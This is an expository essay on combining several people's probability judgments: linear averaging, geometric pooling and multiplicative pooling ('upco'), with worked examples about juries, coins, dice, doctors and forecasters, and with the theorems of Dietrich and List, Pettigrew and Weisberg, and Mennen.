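Suppose the members of a jury are each right 80% of the time, and treat each vote as a credence of 80% or 20% in the defendant's guilt. A vote to convict multiplies the odds by 4, and a vote to acquit divides them by 4. Each vote to acquit therefore cancels one vote to convict. If m jurors vote to convict and n vote to acquit, the final odds are

4^(m − n)

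When we multiply odds, only the margin between votes to convict and votes to acquit matters. Ten unanimous votes to convict give odds of about a million to one, and so do 1,010 votes to convict against 1,000 to acquit. Linear pooling would give 80% in the first case and 50.1% in the second. The multiplicative answer agrees with the Marquis de Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem, in which a majority of independent and fairly reliable voters is more reliable than any one of them.

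Most people would find the unanimous ten much more convincing. Easwaran and colleagues reply that the result is correct if the jurors are independent. They are right, but the result also assumes that we still believe each juror is right 80% of the time. Among 2,010 such jurors, we would expect about 400 to be wrong. When at least 1,000 are wrong, we should conclude that the jurors are less reliable than we thought, or that something misled many of them at once. The ten unanimous jurors give us no such reason for doubt. The intuition is therefore reasonable for real juries, whose reliability nobody knows in advance.

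### When only one person has the evidence

In the earlier example, both geologists read a survey that multiplied the odds of groundwater by 9. Suppose instead that only one of them reads it. The geologists start at 10% and 50%. If they pool by upco and then update on the survey, they get 50%. If the first geologist reads the survey before they pool, both are at 50%, and upco gives 50%. If the second reads it before they pool, they are at 10% and 90%, and upco again gives 50%.

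Geometric and linear pooling also give 50% if either geologist reads the survey before pooling. But if the group pools before learning the result, the two methods give 75% and 79%, as before.

Upco here meets a requirement that Dietrich and List call individualwise Bayesianity. A piece of evidence must have the same effect on the pooled probabilities whether one member learns it before pooling or the whole group learns it afterwards. A rule that violates this requirement is open to the same kind of manipulation as one that violates external Bayesianity.

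Dietrich and List prove that multiplicative rules are the only ones that satisfy individualwise Bayesianity when nobody gives any outcome a probability of zero. One half of the proof is immediate. Let L(A) be the probability of the evidence if outcome A is true. If the first person learns the evidence before pooling, the pooled probability of A is proportional to

P₀(A) × [P₁(A)L(A)] × P₂(A) × … × Pₙ(A)

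If the group learns it afterwards, the pooled probability is proportional to

[P₀(A) × P₁(A) × … × Pₙ(A)] × L(A)

These are the same product.

The other half starts from the fact that any set of credences could have come from even credences and one piece of evidence. Suppose someone considers three outcomes equally probable and then sees evidence whose probabilities under the three outcomes are in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. Their credences are then 50%, 30% and 20%.

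When everyone has even credences, any rule that satisfies individualwise Bayesianity gives some pooled result P₀. If the first person then receives evidence that changes their credences to P₁, by individualwise Bayesianity the new pool must be P₀ updated on that evidence, which is proportional to P₀ × P₁. If the second person receives evidence that changes their credences to P₂, the pool becomes proportional to P₀ × P₁ × P₂. After everyone has updated, the pool is proportional to P₀ × P₁ × … × Pₙ, which is the multiplicative formula.

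This result is cleaner than the ones that support geometric pooling because it requires no continuity condition or third outcome and leaves only P₀ undecided. Dietrich and List show that upco follows if we also require the group to have even credences whenever all its members do. They consider this requirement plausible if the members share no background information. If the members do share some, P₀ has to correct for it.

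Individualwise Bayesianity assumes that the members' evidence is independent, so the proof can't be used to show that a particular group's evidence is independent. If two members each learn a different fact, applying the requirement twice makes the group multiply the two likelihood ratios. Dietrich and List point out that this is wrong when the facts are correlated. A panel with correlated evidence therefore has no reason to accept the requirement.

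### Adding another person's evidence to your own

Easwaran and colleagues treat a peer's opinion as evidence in itself. Dietrich had shown that upco can also recover the evidence behind the opinion, and Pettigrew and Weisberg combine the two arguments in their 2024 paper. The result holds for opinions about objective chances, such as the bias of a coin or the cure rate of a drug.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 25%, 50% or 75%, and you and a friend both start with equal credence in each possibility. You flip it once and see heads, so your credences are now in the ratio 1 to 2 to 3, matching the three chances of heads. Your friend flips it twice and sees two heads, so your friend's credences are in the ratio 1 to 4 to 9. Upco multiplies your credences by your friend's to give 1 to 8 to 27, the same ratio one person would reach after seeing all three heads.

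Multiplying your credences by your friend's works because each person's credences are proportional to their prior times the likelihood of their own data. If your friend started with even credences, their prior drops out of the product, leaving your prior times the likelihoods of both sets of data. The method requires that you and your friend agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis, and that the two sets of data are independent given the hypothesis. Separate flips of the same coin meet both conditions.

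If your friend did not start with even credences, the friend's prior stays in the product. You can divide it out if you know it. Otherwise you end up with the beliefs of someone who first multiplied the two priors together and then saw all the data. For example, a hunch that the coin favours tails might have the same effect on your friend's credences as seeing one extra tail, and upco would then add an imaginary tail to the real data. That may be acceptable if you respect your friend's judgment, but you will not want the hunch in the product if you think it is worthless.

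The restriction to chances is important. In Neyman's example of a coin with an unknown bias, two people who each saw a different flip land heads both put the chance of heads on the next flip at 2/3. Multiplying their odds gives 80%, but the correct answer is 75%. If they instead use upco to pool their full probability distributions over the bias, they get the right distribution and the right forecast of 75%. Multiplying the odds for the next flip fails because the two observations are independent given the bias, but still correlated given only the result of the next flip.

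Pettigrew and Weisberg also show that laypeople can sometimes use upco to resolve disagreements between experts. Suppose one doctor has given a new drug to 10 patients, of whom 8 recovered, and another has given it to 90, of whom 36 recovered. Both began by treating every recovery rate as equally probable. The first now gives the next patient a 75% chance of recovery, and the second gives 40%. A layperson with no data who began with the same even credences can multiply the two doctors' probability curves for the recovery rate. The result is what the layperson would believe after seeing 44 of 100 patients recover, and it gives the next patient a 44% chance.

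The layperson does not have to decide which doctor is more trustworthy or know how many patients each has treated, because the curves already reflect the sample sizes. But besides the two figures of 75% and 40%, the layperson needs reason to believe that the doctors treated different patients and started from even credences. These conditions are realistic for two laboratories that report separate trials, but much less so for two commentators who disagree about a war.

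### Two people and a fair die

Suppose two people each say a fair die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six. Each has odds of 1 to 5, so upco gives odds of 1 to 25, or slightly less than 4%. But if both know the die is fair, they should still say 1/6 after hearing each other.

The calculation goes wrong because multiplying the odds on a two-way question is correct only for people who started at 50%. Someone who started there could reach 1/6 only by finding evidence against a six with a likelihood ratio of 1/5, and two independent pieces of such evidence would leave odds of 1 to 25. But both people here say 1/6 because the die has six equally likely faces, and neither has any evidence against a six.

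The answer changes if they report their credences in all six faces. Each face gets 1/6 × 1/6 = 1/36, and rescaling these products to sum to 1 gives 1/6 again. Easwaran and colleagues point out that, in general, a peer with even credences over k outcomes leaves your credences unchanged, whatever they are. The neutral report is therefore 1/2 per outcome when there are two outcomes and 1/6 when there are six. So the result depends on how we divide up the outcomes, which is itself a serious difficulty.

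The six-way calculation works partly by luck, because the die is fair and everyone therefore starts with equal credences in the six faces. Suppose instead that both people know the die is loaded, with a 1/2 chance of a six and a 1/10 chance of each other face. Neither knows anything else about the next roll. Over all six faces, upco multiplies 1/2 by 1/2 to get 1/4 for a six, and 1/10 by 1/10 to get 1/100 for each other face. After rescaling, the probability of a six is 83%, when it should still be 50%.

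In both cases, the two people would say the same thing however the die was going to land. Their reports therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the full Bayesian calculation leaves the probabilities unchanged. The objection works against multiplying odds whenever two people report a probability. It does not affect the derivation, which applies only if a peer's report depends on the truth in the required way.

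### Experts who are not independent

Mulligan (2019), in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, attacks the second assumption of the derivation. In the example, three professional gamblers are equally good at picking winning horses. Two use the same method, looking at the horses on the morning of the race, and the third uses a mathematical system based on past results. All three are 80% confident in the same horse.

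The first gambler has good reason to become more confident after consulting the third, who agrees but used a different method. The second gambler repeats the first's method, so the first expected to hear 80% and should stay at 80% after consulting the second. Upco gives 94% in both cases.

Mulligan finds it hard to think of any real disagreement between perfectly independent people. Philosophers have similar training, jurors hear the same testimony, and weather forecasters look at the same radar. Mulligan concludes that the independence assumption makes upco "useless for real-world use".

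Easwaran and colleagues had already accepted that basic upco does not handle correlated peers. They suggest raising the odds of such peers to a power below 1. For example, if five peers count as only three independent ones, each gets an exponent of 3/5. They leave open whether any simple formula can handle correlation in general.

Mulligan's objection to this proposal concerns exponents above 1, which Easwaran and colleagues use for peers whose opinions deserve extra weight. Suppose you are at 40% and someone you consider your superior is at 70%. With an exponent of 2 for the superior, you end up at 78%. It is strange to defer to someone so much that you become more confident than they are, especially when your own evidence points the other way. Easwaran and colleagues also noticed a similar effect. An exponent above 1 is appropriate for someone who draws too weak a conclusion from good evidence,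 but experts are not necessarily underconfident. The objection is a sound reason not to use exponents as a measure of expertise, but it does not count against using smaller exponents for people whose evidence overlaps.

Mulligan prefers a formula that Genest and Schervish published in 1985. With one peer, it is

new credence = old credence + λ × (peer's report − the report you expected)

λ measures how much independent insight the peer has. With several peers, you add up the corrections. In the racing example, Mulligan gives the gambler with the same method a λ of 0.01 and an expected report of 80%, and gives the third gambler, who uses a mathematical system, a λ of 0.30 and an expected report of 40%. The first gambler's credence then rises from 80% to 92%, entirely because of the third gambler.

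This formula can deal with dependence, but only if the user can supply λ and the expected report. The expected report matters a good deal. Mulligan says it will often be sensible to expect others to share your opinion. If you do, the formula with one peer becomes a weighted average of the two credences, and synergy disappears. A doctor at 97% who expected the colleague to say 97% would become less confident on hearing 96%. To get the right answer, the doctor has to remember that the colleague might easily have favoured a different dose, and so expect a lower figure on average.

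People can also share their evidence and still make independent mistakes. The two doctors probably read the same chart. Easwaran and colleagues discuss a group of friends splitting a restaurant bill, where everyone can see the total and the only question is whether someone has made an arithmetic error. If one friend's error makes another's no more or less likely, multiplying their odds is reasonable even though they have the same evidence.

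Shared evidence that is not conclusive requires more care. Suppose two meteorologists study the same data, which support either a 60% or a 40% chance of rain. Each is 75% confident that the right reading is 60%, so each forecasts a 55% chance of rain. Their agreement is evidence about the correct reading of the data. Easwaran and colleagues therefore apply upco to the meteorologists' probabilities for the two readings. This raises their confidence in the 60% reading from 75% to 90% and their forecast of rain from 55% to 58%. Multiplying the odds of rain directly would give 60%.

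With two meteorologists the difference is small. If ten all forecast 55%, pooling their readings would bring them very close to 60% but could never take them above it. Multiplying their odds of rain would give 88%, which the data don't support.

Upco is also very sensitive to a single peer who is far too confident. Mulligan (2026), in *The Rational Response to Excessive Confidence*, argues that existing rules for compromising with others give incorrect results when the other person is sure, or almost sure, of being right. If ten peers are at 40% and one is at 99.9%, upco gives 95%, because the ten doubters together reduce the odds by a factor of only about 58, while the confident peer multiplies them by 999. If one peer is at 100% and another at 0%, upco gives no answer, because every product is zero.

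## Averaging probabilities, and how the outcomes are divided

An arithmetic mean limits the harm from one overconfident person. In the earlier case of ten peers at 40% and one at 99.9%, where upco gave 95%, the mean is 45%. The mean probability of an event also stays the same however the other outcomes are divided. Geometric pooling and upco can give a different answer when someone splits an outcome in two.

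### Pooling one event at a time

Dietrich and List use the term eventwise independence for the requirement that the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities that the members give to that event. Under this requirement, a committee pooling its probabilities for snow needs to know each member's probability for snow, but not for hail or wind. Dietrich and List connect the requirement with the democratic idea that a group's opinion on an issue should come from its members' opinions on that issue.

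A second requirement, unanimity preservation, is that when all members hold the same probabilities, the group adopts them. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) essentially proved that, with at least three possible outcomes, only linear pooling with fixed weights meets both requirements.

A proof for two experts and three outcomes A, B and C shows why. Eventwise independence means that the pooled probability of A depends only on the probabilities the two experts give A, and the same goes for B and for "A or B".

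1. If both experts give B zero, the pool must give B zero too. (It does so when the experts agree about everything, and by eventwise independence their views on A and C can't matter.) "A or B" then has the same pooled probability as A, and both experts also give these two events the same numbers. So the function for "A or B" is the function for A. By the same argument it is the function for B, and a single function D serves for every event.
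2. The pooled probabilities of A and B must add up to that of "A or B". If the experts give A the numbers x₁ and x₂ and give B the numbers y₁ and y₂, then D(x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂) = D(x₁, x₂) + D(y₁, y₂).
3. The only functions that satisfy this without ever going negative are weighted sums, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Unanimity preservation makes the weights sum to 1.

The third outcome is essential because geometric pooling, upco and the median also satisfy eventwise independence on a yes-or-no question, where a person's probability for the event fixes their probability against it.

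Under the theorem, a committee also can't give people more weight on the events they know best. Suppose one forecaster is good at predicting rain and another is good at telling sun from cloud. If the committee takes the first forecaster's 60% for rain and the second's 40% for sun and 40% for cloud, its probabilities add up to 140%.

Dietrich and List give two practical arguments for eventwise independence. It lets a committee split a large problem into small ones and pool one event at a time. It also prevents anyone from changing the group's probability of snow by adding hail to the list of questions or removing it. McConway proved that eventwise independence is equivalent to being unaffected by such changes. Any rule that preserves unanimity but lacks eventwise independence must therefore sometimes produce a probability that depends on which outcomes the group distinguishes.

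Eventwise independence is less attractive for events that combine unrelated things. Dietrich and List see no reason why the group's probability for "snow or wind" should depend only on members' probabilities for that combination, when members also have separate opinions about snow and wind. They conclude that linear pooling is defensible as a fair procedure but not as a way of using the members' evidence, partly because it is not externally Bayesian.

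### When one of several models is right

There is at least one situation where the evidence does call for an arithmetic mean. Alex Mennen describes it in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. Several experts or models each give a probability. One of them takes all the available information into account and is well calibrated, the others add nothing useful, and you have no idea which is the good one, even after seeing their figures. The probability of an event A is then

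P(model 1 is right) × P₁(A) + … + P(model n is right) × Pₙ(A)

This is linear pooling, with each weight equal to the probability that the model is right.

Suppose one model gives a dam a 2% chance of overflowing and another gives it 20%, and the two models are equally likely to be right. If we have 200 such dams and each model is right about 100 of them, we should expect 2 + 20 = 22 dams, or 11%, to overflow. The linear pool is also 11%, but the geometric pool is 6.7%, which is too low.

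A commenter on Mennen's essay described a case that breaks the condition about the experts' figures. The probability of an event starts at 50% and drifts up or down as news arrives. Each expert looks at it once, at a random time, and reports it. Whoever looked last knows everything the others knew, so it would be best to copy their forecast, but nobody knows who that is. Since the probability tends to move away from 50% over time, a more extreme forecast probably came later. If two experts say 55% and 95%, the combined forecast should therefore be closer to 95%. The linear pool is midway between them, at 75%, while the geometric pool is 83%. In the commenter's computer simulations, averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and Mennen agreed that the model gave compelling reasons for averaging log odds to do better.

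Philosophers have also asked when a Bayesian who treats other people's opinions as evidence would average them. Romeijn's *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* represents linear pooling as a Bayesian update on those opinions. Under certain modelling assumptions, the weights correspond to how reliably each person's judgment tracks the truth, a quantity familiar from Condorcet's jury theorem. But Baccelli and Stewart point out that, under standard assumptions, linear pooling can't match the Bayesian answer when everyone starts from a common prior, except in trivial cases. This is a serious problem for averaging the opinions of people who share a background and have gathered different evidence, but it doesn't rule out averaging rival models, which usually differ because they start from different assumptions.

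Mennen accepts that averaging probabilities is wrong there, but thinks it is a better quick rule than averaging log odds for someone who has not worked out where the figures came from.

### How much a tiny probability should count

A common complaint about the arithmetic mean is that it ignores differences between very small probabilities. If one expert says 10% and another says 0.1%, the mean is about 5%. If the second expert instead says one in a trillion, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric pool falls from 1% to about one in three million.

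Mennen replies that an extreme probability doesn't always reflect strong evidence. Suppose two experts forecast the exact sequence of a coin's next 20 flips. One gives every sequence the same probability, about one in a million. The other gives a particular sequence 10%. The second expert must know something remarkable about the coin, even though 10% is the less extreme probability.

Mennen also argues that a bad source can distort an average of log odds by any amount, because log odds have no upper or lower limit. Decisions also usually depend on probabilities rather than log odds. For someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster, it matters more whether one expert says 1% or 3% than whether another says 0.01% or 0.0000001%.

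A commenter answered with a lottery example. Nine people put the chance of winning at one in 100 million, and the tenth puts it at one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about 1%, which would make the ticket a very good bet. Averaging the log odds gives about one in 20 million. Another commenter described a case where the tenth person might be right. Ten people estimate the chance of catching a virus that contains a certain genetic sequence. Nine look at the length of the sequence and say one in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The ten estimates are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only the estimates can be right in both.

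### Three experts and three outcomes

Mennen's main objection to averaging log odds concerns a question with three possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Third expert | 25% | 25% | 50% |

The experts are interchangeable and so are the outcomes, so a rule that treats them all alike must give each outcome a probability of 1/3. But if someone asks only about A, the experts' odds are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is 0.48, which corresponds to a probability of 32.5%. Asking about B alone or C alone gives the same result, and the three probabilities add up to only 97.4%.

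| Rule | Pool A against "not A" | Pool A, B and C together |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Geometric | 32.5% | 33.3% |
| Upco | 10% | 33.3% |

An obvious fix is to pool all three outcomes and rescale. Mennen objects that the pooled probability of A then depends on whether anyone has asked about B and C separately. Mennen also shows that this change can't be justified by treating the experts' disagreement about B and C as evidence for A, because splitting "not A" can never lower the geometric pool's probability of A.

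To see why, let sᵢ be the share of expert i's probability for "not A" that goes to B. The remaining share, 1 − sᵢ, goes to C. Splitting the outcome multiplies the weight of "not A", before rescaling, by

geometric mean of the sᵢ + geometric mean of the (1 − sᵢ)

A geometric mean is never larger than the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the two arithmetic means here add up to 1. So the factor is at most 1, and the probability of A rises or stays the same. In the example the factor is 0.96. If you know that every possible answer to a further question would raise your probability of A or leave it unchanged, and that some would raise it, you should already have raised it.

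The argument is sound, but for geometric pooling the size of the effect depends on how much the experts disagree about B and C. If they all split "not A" in the same proportions, the factor is 1 and the pooled probability of A doesn't change. Upco uses products instead of geometric means, so its answer changes even when the experts agree. If two experts both split "not A" evenly, the factor is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. This is why upco gave less than 4% for a six on a fair die when the question had two outcomes, and the correct 1/6 when it had six. The problem is worst for events that people can divide in many ways, such as the possible routes to an AI catastrophe.

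### Evidence about a merged outcome

*A Bayesian Aggregation Paradox*, another LessWrong essay, traces the problem to the step before pooling, when each expert summarizes an opinion about three outcomes as odds for A against "not A". It argues that there is no objective way to summarize evidence in this form.

The reason is that "B or C" doesn't by itself give the evidence E a fixed probability. That probability is a weighted average:

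P(E if B or C) = [P(B) × P(E if B) + P(C) × P(E if C)] / [P(B) + P(C)]

The weights are the prior probabilities of B and C, so two people who agree on how probable the evidence is under each outcome can still disagree about its likelihood ratio for A. One comment on the essay gives the example of a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed. Seeing it land heads is evidence against a fair coin if you thought it was either fair or two-headed, but proves that the coin is fair if you thought it was either fair or two-tailed.

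Applying the formula to the three experts also shows why multiplying summarized likelihood ratios gives the wrong answer. Suppose they all started with 1/3 for each outcome and then found independent evidence. The first expert's evidence is twice as probable under A as under B or C, so its likelihood ratio for A is 2. The second expert's evidence is twice as probable under B as under A or C. Its average probability under B and C is 1.5 times its probability under A, so its likelihood ratio for A is 1/1.5, or 2/3. The third expert's evidence, taken alone, also has a ratio of 2/3. Multiplying the starting odds of 1/2 by 2, 2/3 and 2/3 gives odds of 4/9, or a probability of 31%.

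But after the second expert's evidence, B is twice as probable as C, so the third expert's evidence, which favours C, has an average relative probability of 4/3 under "B or C" and a likelihood ratio of 3/4 for A. The correct odds are 1/2 × 2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, which is a probability of 1/3. Combining full opinions about all three outcomes gives this answer without the correction.

The essay suggests merging outcomes only after the updates. If that is impossible, one can treat the merged outcomes as equally probable, but as the example shows, this becomes inaccurate after the first few updates. The problem disappears if the evidence is equally probable under B and C, because the weights then make no difference.

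In reply to the essay, Mennen attributed the inconsistency in the three-expert example to the experts' different opinions about B and C, not to a hidden assumption of equal starting probabilities. Mennen argued that such an assumption should also make geometric pooling inconsistent when someone changes the scale of a continuous quantity, since treating all side lengths of a square as equally likely is different from treating all areas as equally likely. But geometric pooling gives the same result on both scales, because changing the scale multiplies each expert's probability density by the same factor, which multiplies their geometric mean by that factor too.

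Mennen's test separates geometric pooling from upco, because upco multiplies the scaling factors together. Suppose two experts both think a square's side is equally likely to be any length from 1 to 2 metres. Applied to the side, upco gives a 50% chance that the side is below 1.5 metres. Applied to the area, it gives 58% for the same event, because upco depends on what counts as an even starting point.

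### Two races with three horses

Easwaran and colleagues reject eventwise independence outright. They ask you to imagine that you and a peer have watched a race between three horses, A, B and C.

In the first case, neither of you could see who won, and you both give each horse 1/3. Hearing each other's opinions should change nothing. In the second case, you each have strong, independent evidence that B beat C. You both give A 1/3, B almost 2/3, and C almost nothing. Hearing each other's opinions should make you both more confident in B. The increase has to come from A, because C has hardly any probability left. Upco gives about 20% to A and 80% to B.

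You and your peer gave A the same probability in both cases, but A should stay at 1/3 in the first and fall in the second. No rule that uses only your two probabilities for A can produce both results. Linear pooling is such a rule, and it leaves A at 1/3 in both cases.

The example works only if your evidence is independent, which is also the case in which Mennen accepts that averaging fails.

It doesn't fully answer Mennen's objection, however. Someone who hears only that you both gave A a probability of 1/3, and can't tell which case it is, should settle on a probability between 20% and 33%. Upco on the two-way question gives 20%, the bottom of that range. Easwaran and colleagues are right that opinions about B and C can be relevant to A, but their example does not show that upco is reliable when those opinions are missing.

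Merging outcomes can lose nearly everything a person knows. In another of their examples, you have no idea when Bob's birthday is, and Alice is sure it is either 8 or 9 April, with 50% on each. If you pool only over whether it is 8 April, upco leaves your probability at 1/365, as if Alice had told you nothing. If you pool over all 365 days, both upco and geometric pooling give 50% to each of the two dates. Linear pooling gives each about 25% and spreads the other half over days Alice has ruled out.

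### A coin from an urn

Finer divisions are not always better. Easwaran and colleagues describe two people who draw a coin from an urn. Some coins in the urn are fair, and the rest land heads two thirds of the time. Each person has independent evidence about the mixture of coins, and each is 60% confident that tomorrow's toss will land heads.

Multiplying their odds of heads gives 69%. That can't be right, because no coin in the urn has more than a 2/3 chance of landing heads. Their evidence is about the type of coin, so the pooling should be about that too. If b is a person's credence that the coin is biased, then

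2/3 × b + 1/2 × (1 − b) = 0.6

which gives b = 0.6. Upco raises two credences of 60% in a biased coin to 9/13, or 69%. The probability of heads is then 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/2 × 4/13 = 8/13, or about 62%. (The paper prints 0.63.)

| What upco multiplies | Probability of heads |
|---|---|
| Credences in heads and tails | 69% |
| Credences in all four combinations of coin type and result | 71% |
| Credences in the two coin types, from which heads follows | 62% |

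Dividing the outcomes most finely gives the worst answer. The difference grows with more people, as it did with the meteorologists. If ten people all say 60%, pooling their opinions about the type of coin gives a 66% chance of heads, while multiplying their odds of heads gives 98%.

Linear and geometric pooling give 60% for heads under any of these divisions, because the two people agree about everything. Both methods leave out the small increase that the combined evidence supports, but two people who don't know how to set up the problem would do better to average their probabilities than to multiply their odds of heads.

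Averaging does even better when people estimate a chance from samples of equal size. Suppose two people start out thinking every bias of a coin is equally probable. One then sees 90 heads in 100 flips, and the other sees 50 heads in a different 100. The first puts the chance of heads on the next flip at 89%, and the second puts it at 50%.

| Method | Chance of heads on the next flip |
|---|---|
| Update on all 200 flips | 69.8% |
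| Average the two forecasts | 69.6% |
| Average their log odds | 74% |
| Multiply their odds | 89% |

With large samples, each forecast is close to the frequency that the person saw, and the average of two frequencies from samples of equal size is the overall frequency. Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that when the samples are of equal size and the shared prior is a Beta distribution, as the even prior used here is, the arithmetic mean of the forecasts exactly equals the forecast that comes from geometrically pooling opinions about the bias. If one sample is much larger than the other, the average of the forecasts can be far off.

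### Which outcomes to pool

Suppose each outcome on a coarse list divides into several finer ones. Easwaran and colleagues say it is better to pool on the coarse list if you think that, within each coarse outcome, the probability of your peer reporting any given set of credences is the same whichever finer outcome occurs. The urn meets this condition because, once we know the coin's type, the peers' opinions today are independent of how it lands tomorrow.

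If a peer gives one of two finer outcomes twice the probability of the other, using upco on the fine list means treating the peer's report as twice as probable under the first outcome as under the second. The condition requires the report to be equally probable under both.

Using the coarse list loses nothing in such cases. You update your credences in the coarse outcomes, then divide each new total among the finer outcomes in the same proportions as before, which is Jeffrey conditioning. Bayes' rule on the fine list would also preserve those proportions, because it would multiply your credence in every finer outcome within a coarse one by the same likelihood.

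Easwaran and colleagues apply this to a hike with the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who once wrote that he couldn't tell a beech from an elm. You see a distant tree that could be a beech, an elm, a fir or a spruce.

| | Beech | Elm | Fir | Spruce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Putnam | 30% | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Upco on all four species | 69% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Upco on deciduous or conifer, then your own proportions | 67% | 11% | 7% | 15% |

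You assume that Putnam can't tell a fir from a spruce either, but can tell a deciduous tree from a conifer. Pooling on all four species would make you think a fir more likely than a spruce, based on the credences of someone who can't tell them apart. If you pool on the two broad types instead, you use only what Putnam knows. To do this, you need a view about what the other person can distinguish, which you can't get from their credences alone.

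In *Jeffrey Pooling*, Pettigrew and Weisberg study what happens when you repeat this two-step method with sources who discuss different questions. For example, you might be 40% confident that candidate X will win one seat and 50% confident that candidate Y will win another. One columnist gives X 80%, and another gives Y 60%. After reading each column, you pool your probability for that candidate with the columnist's, then adjust your other credences by Jeffrey conditioning.

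| | Both win | Only X wins | Only Y wins | Neither wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Your credences | 30% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| After the column on X, using upco | 55% | 18% | 9% | 18% |
| After the column on Y as well | 62% | 14% | 10% | 14% |

You reach the same final row if you read the column on Y first, because the column on X always multiplies X's odds of winning by 4 and the column on Y always multiplies Y's odds of winning by 1.5. Hartry Field found the same formula in 1978 for how sensory experience changes beliefs.

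If you average probabilities at the first step, you end up 59% confident in Y if you read about X first, and 63% if you read about Y first. The effect of averaging depends on where you start, so the columnist's 80% multiplies your odds for X by 2.25 in one order and by 2.16 in the other. Pettigrew and Weisberg proved that only upco avoids this dependence on order, assuming that the rule treats the two people alike, leaves two credences of 50% at 50%, is continuous, and gives a higher result when one person is at 50% and the other's credence rises.

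The theorem applies once you have decided which question to pool on. The two-step method agrees with full Bayesian updating if the columnist's opinion is not evidence about anything else once you know whether X has won. This is the same condition as for the coarse list. It fails if the columnist gave X 80% because of a national swing, since that forecast would still be evidence about Y even after X had won.

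Linear pooling also leaves open which probabilities to pool. In the earlier example of two independent tosses, averaging the probabilities of whole sequences made the tosses look connected. Wagner answered that one should obviously average the chances for each coin first, then calculate the probabilities of the sequences from those averages. Easwaran and colleagues agree that this is sometimes right, but point out that the linear pooling formula doesn't require it.

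## Removing the common starting point and the shared evidence

Even with the right list of outcomes, multiplying opinions goes wrong if the people in the pool share a starting point, a piece of evidence, or both. Each person's odds already include the starting point and the evidence they have used, so when upco multiplies the odds, anything shared is counted once for each person who shares it. If we know exactly what is shared, we can divide out the extra copies.

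### Dividing out the baseline

Dietrich derived the correction for the simplest case in *Bayesian Group Belief*. All the experts start from the same prior p. Each then learns something private, and these findings are independent once we know which outcome is true. Let Eᵢ be what expert i learned. By Bayes' rule, someone who had all the evidence would give outcome A a probability proportional to

p(A) × P(E₁ if A) × … × P(Eₙ if A)

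The experts report only their final credences, not these likelihoods. But each expert's credence also came from Bayes' rule, so Pᵢ(A) is proportional to p(A) × P(Eᵢ if A). That makes P(Eᵢ if A) proportional to Pᵢ(A)/p(A). Substituting this for each likelihood gives

p(A) × [P₁(A)/p(A)] × … × [Pₙ(A)/p(A)] = P₁(A) × … × Pₙ(A) / p(A)^(n−1)

You then rescale the results to sum to 1. On a yes-or-no question, you multiply the n experts' odds together and divide by the baseline odds n−1 times. In log odds, the answer is the baseline plus the sum of each expert's shift from it.

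*Opinion pooling under asymmetric information* (Dietrich, 2004), an earlier version of the same work, explains the exponent by counting how often the prior information enters. Each of the n opinions includes it, so it enters n times, and the division removes it n−1 times, leaving it counted once.

Dietrich and List derive the same correction with a shorter argument. If nobody has private evidence, all n opinions equal p, and the group's opinion should too. Multiplicative pooling gives P₀ × pⁿ, which is proportional to p only if the correcting factor P₀ is proportional to 1/p^(n−1).

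The experts never have to explain their evidence. In one of Dietrich's examples, a juror notices a suspicious smile on the defendant's face, which the other jurors might not recognise even if they saw it. The group needs only the juror's opinions before and after taking the smile into account, but it must accept the juror's own view of how strongly the smile points to guilt. Dietrich defends this by saying that the others may have no view of their own. However, a juror who reads too much into smiles passes the whole mistake on to the group.

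The correction works for the two people who both know a die is fair. Their odds of 1/5 for a six multiply to 1/25, and dividing by the baseline odds of 1/5 brings them back to 1/5, or a probability of 1/6. It also works for the loaded die, where upco gave the wrong answer even when it pooled all six faces.

But merging outcomes still causes problems, as it did for the three experts who each favoured a different outcome. The private findings have to be independent given each outcome on the list, and findings that are independent given B and given C are usually not independent given "B or C".

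### How much the baseline matters

Suppose two experts both give an event a probability of 10%, and their private evidence is independent.

| Baseline | Likelihood ratio behind each report of 10% | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11 | 55% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 19% |
| 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.11 | 1.2% |

In the top row, each expert has found strong evidence for a very unlikely event. Neither thinks it will happen, but someone with both experts' evidence would think it more likely than not. The bottom row shows the result of upco.

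A higher baseline lowers the pooled probability because, Dietrich explains, the table keeps the reports fixed. If an expert ends at 10%, a higher starting point means that the expert's own evidence was less favourable. This lowers the pooled probability more than the higher start raises it, because the pool counts the baseline only once but includes the evidence from every expert.

Everyday background knowledge can have the same effect. Easwaran and colleagues describe friends in Southern California planning a beach day who know that it is sunny there 80% of the time. A friend who says 80% has told you nothing new. Suppose you are at 80% and two friends, who have each seen a different forecast, say 60%. Upco raises your probability of sun to 90%, because it treats any figure above 50% as evidence of sun. Dividing out the common baseline of 80% lowers your probability to 36%, because both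 friends have found evidence of clouds.

Another of their examples starts with three people who share what they know and agree on 70%. You stay home while the other two collect separate evidence, and each comes back at 80%. You should now be at 87%, because you have the evidence from both. If only one of them had gone, you would adopt that person's 80%.

The formula becomes very sensitive to the baseline as the group grows. If ten experts all say 10% and the baseline is also 10%, the pooled probability is 10%. With a baseline of 9%, the pooled probability rises to 24%, and with a baseline of 11%, it falls to 4%. Each expert has moved only slightly from the baseline, but the formula adds up ten of these movements as evidence. Few panels could state their common starting point to within one percentage point, and many members could not say what they would have thought without their private evidence.

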